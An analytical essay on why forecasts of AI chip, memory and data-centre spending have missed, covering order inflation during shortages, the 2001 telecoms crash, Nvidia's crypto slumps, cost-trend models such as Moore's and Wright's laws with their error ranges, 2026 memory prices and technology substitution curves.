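Some analysts expected the boom to end in 2025. That February, van Gerven reported in *Analysts* (2025) that two of them thought hyperscalers' spending would "hit a wall" within months. One of the two, Jim Handy of the memory-market research firm Objective Analysis, pointed out that hyperscalers' capital spending had risen from about 12% of revenue to 17%, and argued that shareholders would object to the lower returns.

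They did not object strongly enough, as spending by the four largest companies grew by 64% in 2025. Handy repeated the warning that December in Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025), when the share had reached 25%. But according to Fitzgerald, spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier.

Handy was right that spending was outrunning revenue but wrong, so far, about how long investors would tolerate this. He also wrote that a downturn was "unavoidable" but its timing was hard to predict. Because that forecast has no date, no outcome can disprove it, and it is of little use to someone deciding when to build a factory.

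Memory makers also had doubts, and didn't foresee the boom even though they were taking the orders. They contribute to the joint forecasts of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, and Handy shows that WSTS lowered its forecast of 2025 memory revenue before raising it again.

Forecasts of business adoption, by contrast, were too high. Bajarin cites an early survey in which chief technology officers expected nearly universal use of AI by the end of 2024. Later surveys of chief information officers found AI in production at 30% of companies in 2024 and 39% in 2025. In another 2024 survey, 52% of respondents had at least one use of AI running, but only 10% had it in production at scale.

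Spending still roughly matched the forecasts. Two forecasts from 2023 put spending on generative AI software at about $150 billion a year within three years. Creative Strategies now estimates $175 billion to $200 billion for 2026, although its figure also covers services and computing. Fewer companies than expected adopted AI fully, but those that did used it more than expected, so a forecaster could have badly overestimated adoption and still been nearly right about spending.

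### Units, prices and the edge of the market

A forecast of sales in dollars can be wrong because buyers purchase a different number of chips, because they pay a different price, or because analysts change what they count. The errors multiply:

actual sales ÷ forecast sales = error in units × error in price × change in market boundary

Suppose a forecaster predicts sales of 1 million accelerators at $20,000 each, or $20 billion. Vendors then sell 1.5 million at $30,000 each, and analysts start counting the networking equipment sold with them, which adds 20%. The reported market is $54 billion, or 2.7 times the forecast (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2), but buyers have only 1.5 times as many chips as predicted.

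Outsiders can't split the $125 billion forecast this way because Creative Strategies doesn't give the number of chips behind it. The packaging forecast, however, was in wafers, so its error was entirely in units. According to the same forecast, there was little chance that packaging would remain a bottleneck after 2024, but TSMC still described capacity as tight in July 2026.

In its retrospective, Creative Strategies identifies price as the larger problem in its forecast for the whole chip industry. It had modelled factory output but admits it underestimated how much the shortage would let suppliers charge. It now expects the industry to ship only 25% to 30% more chips in 2028 than in 2025, at an average price nearly 185% higher. Revenue would rise by about 260%, and almost all of that increase depends on prices staying high.

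Higher prices also raise capital spending without adding any computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 guidance from $200 billion in January to $220 billion in July, and Kindig reports that the added $20 billion was to cover more expensive memory. TrendForce forecasts nearly $920 billion in AI server revenue in 2027 and attributes this to both more shipments and higher prices per rack, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

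The early forecasts also left out parts of the market. One from March 2023 estimated that the 40 to 60 large models companies might build within two years would add $10 billion to $15 billion to demand for GPUs. That estimate covered training but not inference. Forecasts of memory sales focused mainly on HBM, but AI servers also needed larger amounts of ordinary memory, and HBM production took up factory space that manufacturers would otherwise have used for ordinary memory.

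SemiAnalysis's downward revision cut the dollar value of its forecast by more than the volume. The new forecast is about $1.6 trillion lower over 2027 to 2030. Adding up the yearly figures gives roughly $3.1 trillion instead of $4.7 trillion, a fall of 34%. Forecast total silicon area in accelerators, a reasonable measure of volume, fell by only 17% over 2026 to 2030, according to 钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, a Chinese news report. 456X Semi-AI attributes the revision largely to falling prices.

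If both falls covered the same years, spending per unit of silicon would be about 20% lower. The forecast for 2026 hardly changed, so volume after 2026 must fall by somewhat more than 17%. Lower volume and lower prices therefore seem to matter about equally. For Broadcom, only the price changed, with an 11% cut to revenue from custom accelerators over five years and no cut to the number of chips.

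### Why a run of underestimates says little about the next forecast

Kindig argues, roughly, that forecasters always underestimate AI and that anyone using a forecast should adjust it upward. Bajarin ends by asking whether his firm is still too cautious.

These misses aren't independent. The forecasts of memory, packaging and capital spending were all too low because of the same AI hardware boom, which is the only one so far and hasn't ended. Counting each miss as separate evidence of bias would overstate the case that such forecasts are generally too low.

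A cautious rule will also produce forecasts that are too low in every year of a boom and too high in the year the boom ends. Suppose a forecaster always assumes that growth in capital spending will be half the previous year's. The four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and will spend about $730 billion in 2026 if they meet the midpoint of their guidance.

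| Year | Growth the year before | Forecast under the rule | Actual or guided | Relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 62% | $328 billion | $410 billion | +25% |
| 2026 | 64% | $541 billion | $730 billion | +35% |
| 2027, if spending stays flat | 78% | $1,015 billion | $730 billion | −28% |

The rule assumes half the previous growth rate for 2027, as it did for earlier years, but after three years of fast growth that still means a large increase in spending. Its forecast is close to the figure of about $1 trillion that many analysts now predict for 2027. The analysts' forecasts would be much too high if spending merely stopped growing, though they may consider them conservative.

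Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. An analyst whose forecasts have been too low three times may start copying the companies' guidance or adding a margin, which removes the old bias. Someone who uses that forecast and adds another margin is correcting the same error twice.

Forecasts could still be too low for another year or so. By Kindig's figures, 2025 spending was 46% above the forecasts of early 2025, and guidance for 2026 was 39% above the forecasts of November 2025. If 2027 spending beats the August 2026 consensus of $934.5 billion by 39%, it will reach $1.3 trillion. Nvidia's Colette Kress expects that amount from the top five hyperscalers, so another underestimate is entirely possible. Companies have already made many of their commitments for 2027 but far fewer for 2029 or 2030, so the recent record is a much weaker guide to those later years.

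### How shortages inflate orders

Orders are a poor measure of demand during a shortage because buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in final demand become increasingly large swings in orders further up the supply chain.

Suppose three companies each need 100 chips every quarter, and the only supplier can make 200. The supplier divides them in proportion to orders. In the first quarter each company orders 100 and receives 67, or two-thirds of its order. Expecting the same fraction again, each orders 150 in the second quarter. Because all three do this, each still receives 67, now only 44% of its order. In the third quarter each orders 225.

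Orders more than double in six months, so the supplier doubles its capacity to 400 chips. The companies haven't yet changed their orders when the new factory opens, so each receives 133 chips. Each company then has 33 spare chips and orders only 67 for the next quarter.

| Quarter | Real need | Orders | Capacity | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 450 | 200 | 200 |
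| 3 | 300 | 675 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 300 | 675 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 300 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Orders fall by 70% between the fourth and fifth quarters, although the need for chips has not changed. The shortage was real, since 200 chips were too few, but the supplier mistook the size of the order book for the size of the shortage. Once the spare chips are gone, orders settle at 300 and a quarter of the factory's capacity stays idle.

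Double ordering is a variant in which a company places the same order with two suppliers, intending to cancel the order that is slower to arrive. Each supplier counts the full amount as demand for its own product.

Orders can also grow at each step without any shortage, because everyone adds a safety margin. *AI产业里的牛鞭效应甩到哪一步了？*, a 2026 post on the Chinese investment blog 起朱楼宴宾客, repeats the example of a shop whose sales of bottled water rise from 100 a day to 110. The shopkeeper orders 120, the distributor orders 140, and the factory makes 180, so a 10% rise in sales leads to an 80% rise in production.

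The blog compares the shop to AI labs, which sign contracts for more computing than they currently use. But it notes that a shop pays for its stock out of sales, while the labs pay largely with investors' money, so their sales don't limit their orders in the same way.

Shortages in AI hardware have moved from one part to another. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) traces them from GPUs in 2023, when renting an H100 could cost over $9 an hour, to memory, then general-purpose processors, and finally hard disks in 2026. Some of these parts fell in price before they became scarce, because buyers were spending on GPUs instead. Their suppliers therefore had little reason to expand when extra capacity would have helped most.

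Handy writes that when memory goes from shortage to surplus, prices fall to the cost of production in about two quarters, and that in many past cases they fell by 60%. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) writes that the present shortage could lead to overcapacity.

The clearest examples of inflated requests today are for electricity. SemiAnalysis reports that developers have asked American utilities for over a terawatt of power for large new sites, up from over half a terawatt in December 2025. It considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative and leaves improbable projects out of its own forecast. A forecaster who counted every request as real demand would repeat the supplier's mistake in the table.

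### Telecoms and optical fibre, 1998 to 2001

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and start-ups laid optical fibre for internet traffic that many people believed was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, a network owned by the telecoms company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, checked the claim against the available data and found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but had since been doubling only about once a year.

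Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years.

Better hardware added to the surplus. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. By 2000, a fibre that had carried 2.5 billion bits a second on one colour could carry 800 billion on 80 colours, at 10 billion each, a 320-fold increase. The world therefore needed much less new fibre than even a correct traffic forecast would have suggested. In September 2002 the Wall Street Journal cited an estimate that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use.

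In late 2000 Cisco, the largest maker of equipment for directing internet traffic, had grown for about 40 quarters in a row and still expected revenue to grow by more than 50% over the year. Parts were scarce, so it committed to large purchases from suppliers, while some customers placed the same order with several sellers. Then many start-ups ran out of money. Cisco's revenue fell by 30% in a single quarter, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion in the three months to April 2001, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory.

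Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year throughout the crash. The forecasters were right that people would use the internet far more, and most of the fibre eventually came into use. But the equipment makers needed new orders every quarter, and customers with years of spare capacity had no reason to place them.

### Nvidia and cryptocurrency, 2018

Nvidia has been through something similar on a smaller scale. In 2017 people began buying its gaming GPUs to mine cryptocurrencies, which means doing large numbers of calculations in return for newly issued coins. Shops ran out of cards, and prices rose well above those recommended. Nvidia sold most of the cards through distributors and retailers, so it could not tell how many went to miners.

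Nvidia's forecast was poor even for the products it made specifically for cryptocurrency mining, whose sales it could measure. These products brought in $289 million in the quarter to April 2018. Nvidia expected about $100 million in the next quarter and received $18 million.

By November 2018, cryptocurrency prices had fallen, miners had stopped buying, and retailers still had months of stock. That month, Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the quarter to January 2019, down from $3.2 billion the quarter before, but actual revenue was $2.2 billion. Gaming revenue was 45% lower than a year earlier, and Nvidia's own inventory had doubled over the year to about $1.6 billion.

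A similar slump followed in 2022. In May of that year, Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter ending in July, but actual revenue was $6.7 billion, 17% lower. Nvidia made this error less than three months ahead, despite having excellent information about its products. It also took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory.

### Is the present boom similar?

The main difference from the telecoms boom is that customers are using what they have bought. According to Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, almost all the fibre was unused in 2002, whereas Oracle reported that its GPUs were 97.9% in use. Oracle also renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. CoreWeave is "largely sold out through 2027", and its prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Rental prices are better evidence of demand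 than orders, because customers can cancel duplicate orders but have to pay for what they rent.

Nvidia also knows its buyers better than it did in 2018. Most of its revenue now comes from companies it deals with closely, and it can see whether they have land and power for the chips. The largest buyers are very profitable, unlike most of the start-ups that laid fibre.

But this evidence is mostly about the present. Gaming cards were scarce and expensive in early 2018 too, and nobody could have used their price to predict the end of the year. A chip counted as "in use" may also be rented but idle, since a customer who fears a shortage might hold on to computing power it doesn't yet need. Meta has said it will sell excess computing capacity. The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’* notes that investors could read this either as a sensible way to make money or as a sign that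 Meta bought too much.

Some companies' order books also look as they would in a shortage. The television presenter Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive told him the company was "10 times oversubscribed for 2027". If the same customers applied to several cloud companies, real demand is much less than ten times supply. Lumentum, which makes optical components, says it is sold out for the next five years. It was once part of JDS Uniphase, one of the companies that lost most in the 2001 crash.

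This boom most resembles earlier ones in its finances. 起朱楼宴宾客 estimates that customers will pay $150 billion to $250 billion for AI in 2026, with some double counting, while hyperscalers spend over $700 billion. The four largest hyperscalers had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) over the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the last quarter. The hyperscalers can borrow, but they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate out of their own income.

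Smaller buyers are more exposed. Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That group includes the neoclouds, and SemiAnalysis now considers their access to finance riskier. Nvidia's financial support for some of its customers resembles the loans that telecoms equipment makers gave to start-ups. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, of which $390 billion is for supply and the rest is to customers.

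If demand fell short, orders might not shrink as smoothly as in the three-company example. 起朱楼宴宾客 argues that the AI industry's long contracts would delay the adjustment, which would then come through defaults, write-downs and asset sales. Phillips (2026), in *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks*, argues that idle GPUs lose their value quickly, whereas fibre could wait underground until someone needed it. Rising rents for older chips are evidence against this for now, but they reflect a shortage that a glut would end.

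On balance, the evidence against a glut is good for 2026 and fairly good for 2027. For later years the comparison with telecoms seems reasonable, because suppliers are building factories for demand that depends on AI revenue growing very fast for several more years. Some analysts already expect a sharp slowdown. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that UBS forecast in July that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028.

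Nvidia could probably survive a write-off like Cisco's, which equaled a third of Cisco's revenue in its best quarter before the crash. A write-off of the same proportion of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue would be about $39 billion, which is a tenth of its supply commitments and less than the $65.3 billion of profit it made that quarter. A memory maker or neocloud that had borrowed to expand would be much less able to absorb a similar loss.

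## Extrapolating the price and performance of chips

To turn a forecast of chip spending into a forecast of computing power, forecasters have to assume how much computing a dollar will buy. Most extend the past trend in price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides. Two simple rules for doing this are widely used, and economists have tested both on many products besides chips.

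### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Economists use a more general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost in t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here e is about 2.718, and μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, which is negative when cost falls. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates μ for transistors at −0.50, which means their cost fell by about 39% a year.

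Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It links cost to experience instead of time:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^ω

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so an ω of −0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling. The estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) imply a fall of 44% per doubling for transistors and 38% for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers.

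Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. Suppose cumulative output has doubled every year and cost has fallen by 20% a year. If annual production then stays flat, cumulative output grows by 50% in the next year and 33% in the year after. Under Wright's law, cost would fall by only 12% and then 9%, while under Moore's law it would keep falling by 20% a year. A collapse in chip orders like the telecoms crash of 2001 would therefore slow the fall in cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

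### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, which ranged from milk production to DNA sequencing. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes in cost, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, at horizons of up to 20 years, to compare with actual costs.

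They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by μ plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost and not from a line fitted through the past. If the shocks are independent, the expected size of the error is:

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

In this formula, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and t is the number of years ahead. The error is in units of yearly volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. The t in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and t²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. The fraction in front accounts for the volatility also being estimated. The formula holds only if m is greater than 3.

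With ten past changes and a volatility of 0.15, about that of solar panels, the mean squared error at four years is 9/7 × 5.6, or 7.2. Multiplying its square root, 2.68, by 0.15 gives an error of 0.40 in log cost. Since e^0.40 is about 1.5, the forecast would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. At ten years the typical error is a factor of 2.1.

The squared errors Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice as large as this formula predicts. They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to come before another good year, and a bad year before another bad one. Their corrected formula adds a parameter θ for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next:

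mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

The table applies both formulas to ten past changes, with θ at 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors.

| Technology and yearly volatility | 4 years, simple | 4 years, corrected | 10 years, simple | 10 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Transistors, 0.24 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
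| DRAM, 0.38 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 13 |

If its price kept falling at the average rate, DRAM would become about 90 times cheaper in ten years. The typical forecast error is a factor of 13, so a fall of anywhere from 7-fold to 1,200-fold would not be surprising.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the errors, which partly explains the good match. The θ values they measured for individual technologies average only 0.25. They also excluded technologies that had not improved, but a forecaster can't know in advance which ones those will be. The test did include technologies whose trend changed abruptly, so the errors already reflect some surprises.

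Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 of the technologies. Even with the true future output, which no real forecaster would know, it performed only slightly better than Moore's law. The two rules are almost equivalent because cumulative output usually grows at a nearly constant rate. For transistors, the logarithm of cumulative output grew by 0.582 a year. Multiplying this by ω, which is −0.849, gives −0.494, almost exactly the rate of decline in cost over time.

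Wright's law is also awkward to apply to accelerators because it is unclear what counts as experience. TSMC makes accelerators with processes it also uses for phone chips, so its experience grows much more slowly than the number of accelerators. Moore's law is simpler and about as accurate, except for forecasting what would happen if production changed.

### Two centuries of cheaper computing

A trend in the cost of computing can continue after the hardware that produced it has been replaced. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of a calculation from 1850, when people did most arithmetic by hand, to 2006. He compared 253 machines with hand calculation, whose speed he set at 1. At that speed, it takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

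Computers took on new tasks over the period, so Nordhaus had to link several tests. To check the result, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in his linked series. The figures for machines before 1945 are much rougher, and some estimates of their performance differ by a factor of three.

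Adjusted for inflation, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Before the 1940s, performance per dollar improved by only about 3% a year. From around 1944, cost fell by about 31% a year until 1980 and 47% a year after that. This rapid decline began two decades before Moore's observation, on machines without integrated circuits, and continued as transistors and then microprocessors replaced vacuum tubes.

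The trend lasted because buyers wanted calculations and switched devices whenever a new one did them more cheaply. Nordhaus's series switches devices when buyers did, so it could continue with the next technology when one stopped improving.

But this also means the series can't show when a particular technology will stall. Suppose the performance per dollar of one kind of chip improves by 30% a year for ten years and then stops improving, and its successor arrives five years later. The average improvement over the 15 years is 19% a year. Someone who applied this average in year ten would expect performance per dollar to rise 2.4-fold over the next five years, when it would actually stay flat.

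New hardware can also make progress faster than past trends suggest. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the earlier trend of 3% a year would have expected the cost of computing to fall by less than two-thirds by 1980, but it fell about 400,000-fold.

The cost of computing has continued to fall since Nordhaus's study, but the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s, according to Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). Their analysis includes new kinds of chip and cloud computing.

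### The trend in accelerators

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.49, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of 1.7, which is more than half of the growth in supply.

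The 49% is an average, and progress was very uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% for the yearly rate. This range measures uncertainty about the past trend and gives little information about the error of a forecast. Three years of data contain only two yearly changes, too few to estimate that error with Farmer and Lafond's formula.

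Their data offer a rough substitute, because technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.32 for a technology improving as fast as accelerators. If the computing a dollar buys grew 49% a year, it would be 54 times as much after ten years. Even with ten yearly changes as data, the typical error in that forecast would be a factor of about 9, so the true multiple could easily be 6 or 470.

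The average also depends on who is buying. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 sold with a general-purpose processor) has 2.3 times the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, and that Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times. Much of this gap is profit margin, because Epoch AI values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. If buyers who spent everything on GB300s moved half their budget to TPUs at that price, average price-performance would get a one-time increase of 76% without any new technology.

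### Where the gains came from

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2016 P100 with its 2025 GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, which cancels most of the benefit of using fewer bits. Without that adjustment, performance rose about 700-fold, from 21 trillion operations per second in 16 bits to 15,000 trillion in 4 bits.

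Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough split of that improvement. The GB300's silicon area is an estimate, since Nvidia says only that the chip's two dies are about as large as its manufacturer can make them.

| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon in each package | 2.6 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 8.7 |
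| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 6 |
| All four multiplied together | about 700 |

The third factor comes mainly from matrix units, dedicated blocks of multiply-accumulate circuits. The P100 had none. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates from limited data that using matrix units with 16-bit numbers is about 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gain from introducing matrix units can't be repeated, although designers can still improve them.

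Narrower number formats can also add little more speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. The extra speed would be useful only if models still worked well enough with so few bits, and they may not.

Manufacturers can add more silicon for some time, but a die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, the largest area a standard lithography machine exposes at once. Nvidia got past this limit by joining two dies, and could join more. But every additional die costs money and needs power, so joining dies raises performance per package much more than performance per dollar. Power per package has already risen from 300 watts to 1,400.

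Transistor density is the only one of the four that has improved steadily for decades and makes each transistor cheaper, although newer processes cost more per wafer. It has contributed little recently. Between the H100 and the GB300, 16-bit speed rose about 2.5-fold and the number of transistors 2.6-fold, but silicon area roughly doubled, so density rose only about 30%.

Chip speed has grown more slowly but more steadily when measured in a single number format. A 2017 study cited by Epoch AI found that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2017. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, and counts matrix units and special number formats as additional gains. For the 2030s, 36% therefore seems a safer starting point than a rate that includes gains designers have already used up, though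 even 36% depends partly on chips getting larger and hotter.

Memory bandwidth has improved even more slowly, doubling every 4.1 years according to *Trends in machine learning hardware*. If speed doubled every 2.3 years for a decade, it would grow about 20-fold while bandwidth grew about 5-fold, and chips would spend even more time waiting for data.

### How far present transistors can go

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a part called the gate controls a current. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so they could fit more on a chip without using more power. These voltage reductions largely stopped in the mid-2000s. At room temperature, the gate voltage of an ordinary transistor must change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Reducing the current 10,000-fold therefore takes at least 0.24 volts, and engineers need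 a margin on top of that, so chips still run at about 0.7 volts.

Transistors also can't shrink indefinitely, because when the gate is very short, current leaks through even if the transistor is off. Manufacturers now wrap the gate around the channel that carries the current, which gives them better control but doesn't remove the limit. Process names such as "3-nanometre" are misleading because the transistors are much larger than that.

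In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. They fitted a model to data on nearly 2,000 GPUs and assumed that transistors could shrink to roughly the size of a silicon atom. The model predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs performing 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second.

By that measure, progress has already nearly stopped. The H100 does about 67 trillion such operations a second and the GB300 about 80 trillion. This hardly affected AI, because designers used the extra transistors for matrix units and narrower formats instead. The estimated limit may well be right, but it would have been a very poor forecast of AI computing.

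Energy may be a better guide, since calculations in every number format use it. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the energy efficiency of chips made with ordinary silicon transistors could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold. From the H100 to the GB300, the number of 16-bit operations per watt rose by only about a quarter. The physical limit is therefore a long way off, and slow engineering progress is more likely than that limit to hold back accelerators in the early 2030s. Engineers have repeatedly predicted the end of optical lithography, the method that prints the circuits, but it is still in use.

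### The memory price rises of 2026

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter (Evertiq, 2026). *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports another substantial rise in the second quarter and a shortage of almost every kind of memory. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) forecasts a further rise of 13% to 18% in the third quarter, and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026) gives a forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth.

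Even without the second quarter, these forecasts compound to a price increase of about 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold in a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM became about 36% cheaper in an average year. Under their model, with a volatility of 0.38, prices would rise in about one year in eight, but a rise this large is more than three standard deviations from the average. Either memory prices have larger shocks than the model allows, or the market has changed.

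The model also assumes that every shock is permanent. If so, DRAM will start getting cheaper again at its usual rate but stay about three years behind its old trend. However, it could return to the trend quickly, because the shortage has raised the price of memory far more than the cost of making it. Handy described memory prices falling quickly after earlier shortages, which supports this possibility.

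No DRAM surplus is expected in 2027. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31% by the end of that year. Prices are rising more slowly partly because long-term contracts cap them for nearly half of purchases, according to Yicai's Chinese-language news report *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

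AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, Epoch AI found, so their buyers can't get much more by outbidding other industries. Manufacturers make HBM from DRAM, and some shift production to ordinary DRAM when it becomes more profitable. HBM3e, the type in most 2025 accelerators, used to cost four to five times as much as ordinary server memory. TrendForce expected this ratio to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026 and saw more room for HBM3e prices to rise, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

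TrendForce estimates that HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, the 192 gigabytes of memory on a TPUv7 would cost $4,600 to $8,400, although the TPUv7 uses the older HBM3e. Epoch AI estimated that the entire TPUv7 cost $4,600 to $5,500 to make.

Epoch AI's 49% trend includes none of this, because the data end in 2025. According to Epoch AI, memory was already 63% of the component cost of AI chips by then, up from 52% in early 2024, while processor dies were 13%. Suppose a year's progress would normally improve price-performance by 49%, but the price of HBM doubles. If memory is 63% of the cost of making a TPUv7, the $11,700 Google pays would rise by about 27%, and the improvement would shrink to 17%. Nvidia's prices include a larger margin, so passing on only the additional cost would raise them by about 17% and leave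 an improvement of 27%. If the price of HBM tripled, the TPU's price-performance would be slightly worse than the year before.

The effect on whole data centres could be larger, because servers also contain ordinary memory and storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total capital spending grew 50% in 2027, as TrendForce then expected, the amount left for everything else would fall by about 9%. Even with the 60% growth TrendForce forecast in October, that amount would fall by about 3%.

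This is hard to reconcile with the companies' plans to build many more data centres in 2027, so 68% may be too high. But even a smaller rise in memory's share would mean that computing power grows more slowly than one would expect from spending. A forecaster who multiplies 2027 spending by a price-performance trend from 2023 to 2025 will probably predict too much computing power, even if spending and processors' progress both turn out as expected.

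## How one hardware technology takes over from another

Nordhaus's cost series includes each device that buyers moved to, but a forecast of GPU or HBM sales fails if buyers move to another technology. Researchers call this shift "substitution" and have a simple model of how it proceeds once it has begun.

### The Fisher-Pry curve

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed that a new technology's share of sales follows this equation:

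ln(f / (1 − f)) = a(t − t₀)

Here f is the new technology's share of sales, t is the year, t₀ is the year the share reaches 50%, and a is the speed of the takeover. The fraction f/(1 − f) is the number of new units sold for every old one, so it is 0.25 when a fifth of sales are new. In this equation, the ratio grows by the same factor, e^a, every year. The share follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the end. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/a years, or about nine years if a is 0.5.

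The model depends on three strong assumptions. The two technologies must serve the same need, so that a buyer of one doesn't also need the other. A new technology that has won a few percent of sales must go on to win nearly all of them. The ratio of the new technology's sales to the old one's must keep growing at the same rate, whatever happens to prices or the size of the market.

Fisher and Pry found that the curve fitted a wide variety of past substitutions very well, including margarine for butter and detergent for soap. But in these cases the new product had already taken hold, so a forecaster can learn little from them about products that won 5% of a market and stopped there.

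Robinson argues in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that simple competitive models mislead because technologies also complement each other and develop together. Coccia (2019) makes a similar criticism in *Technological Parasitism*. GPUs and custom accelerators, for example, compete for buyers, but sales of both pay for TSMC's new packaging lines. Coccia also quotes Fisher and Pry's own caution that the speed of a substitution reflects the imbalance between the two competitors and is not a simple measure of technical progress, so a slow takeover can mean that both technologies are improving quickly.

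### First adoption

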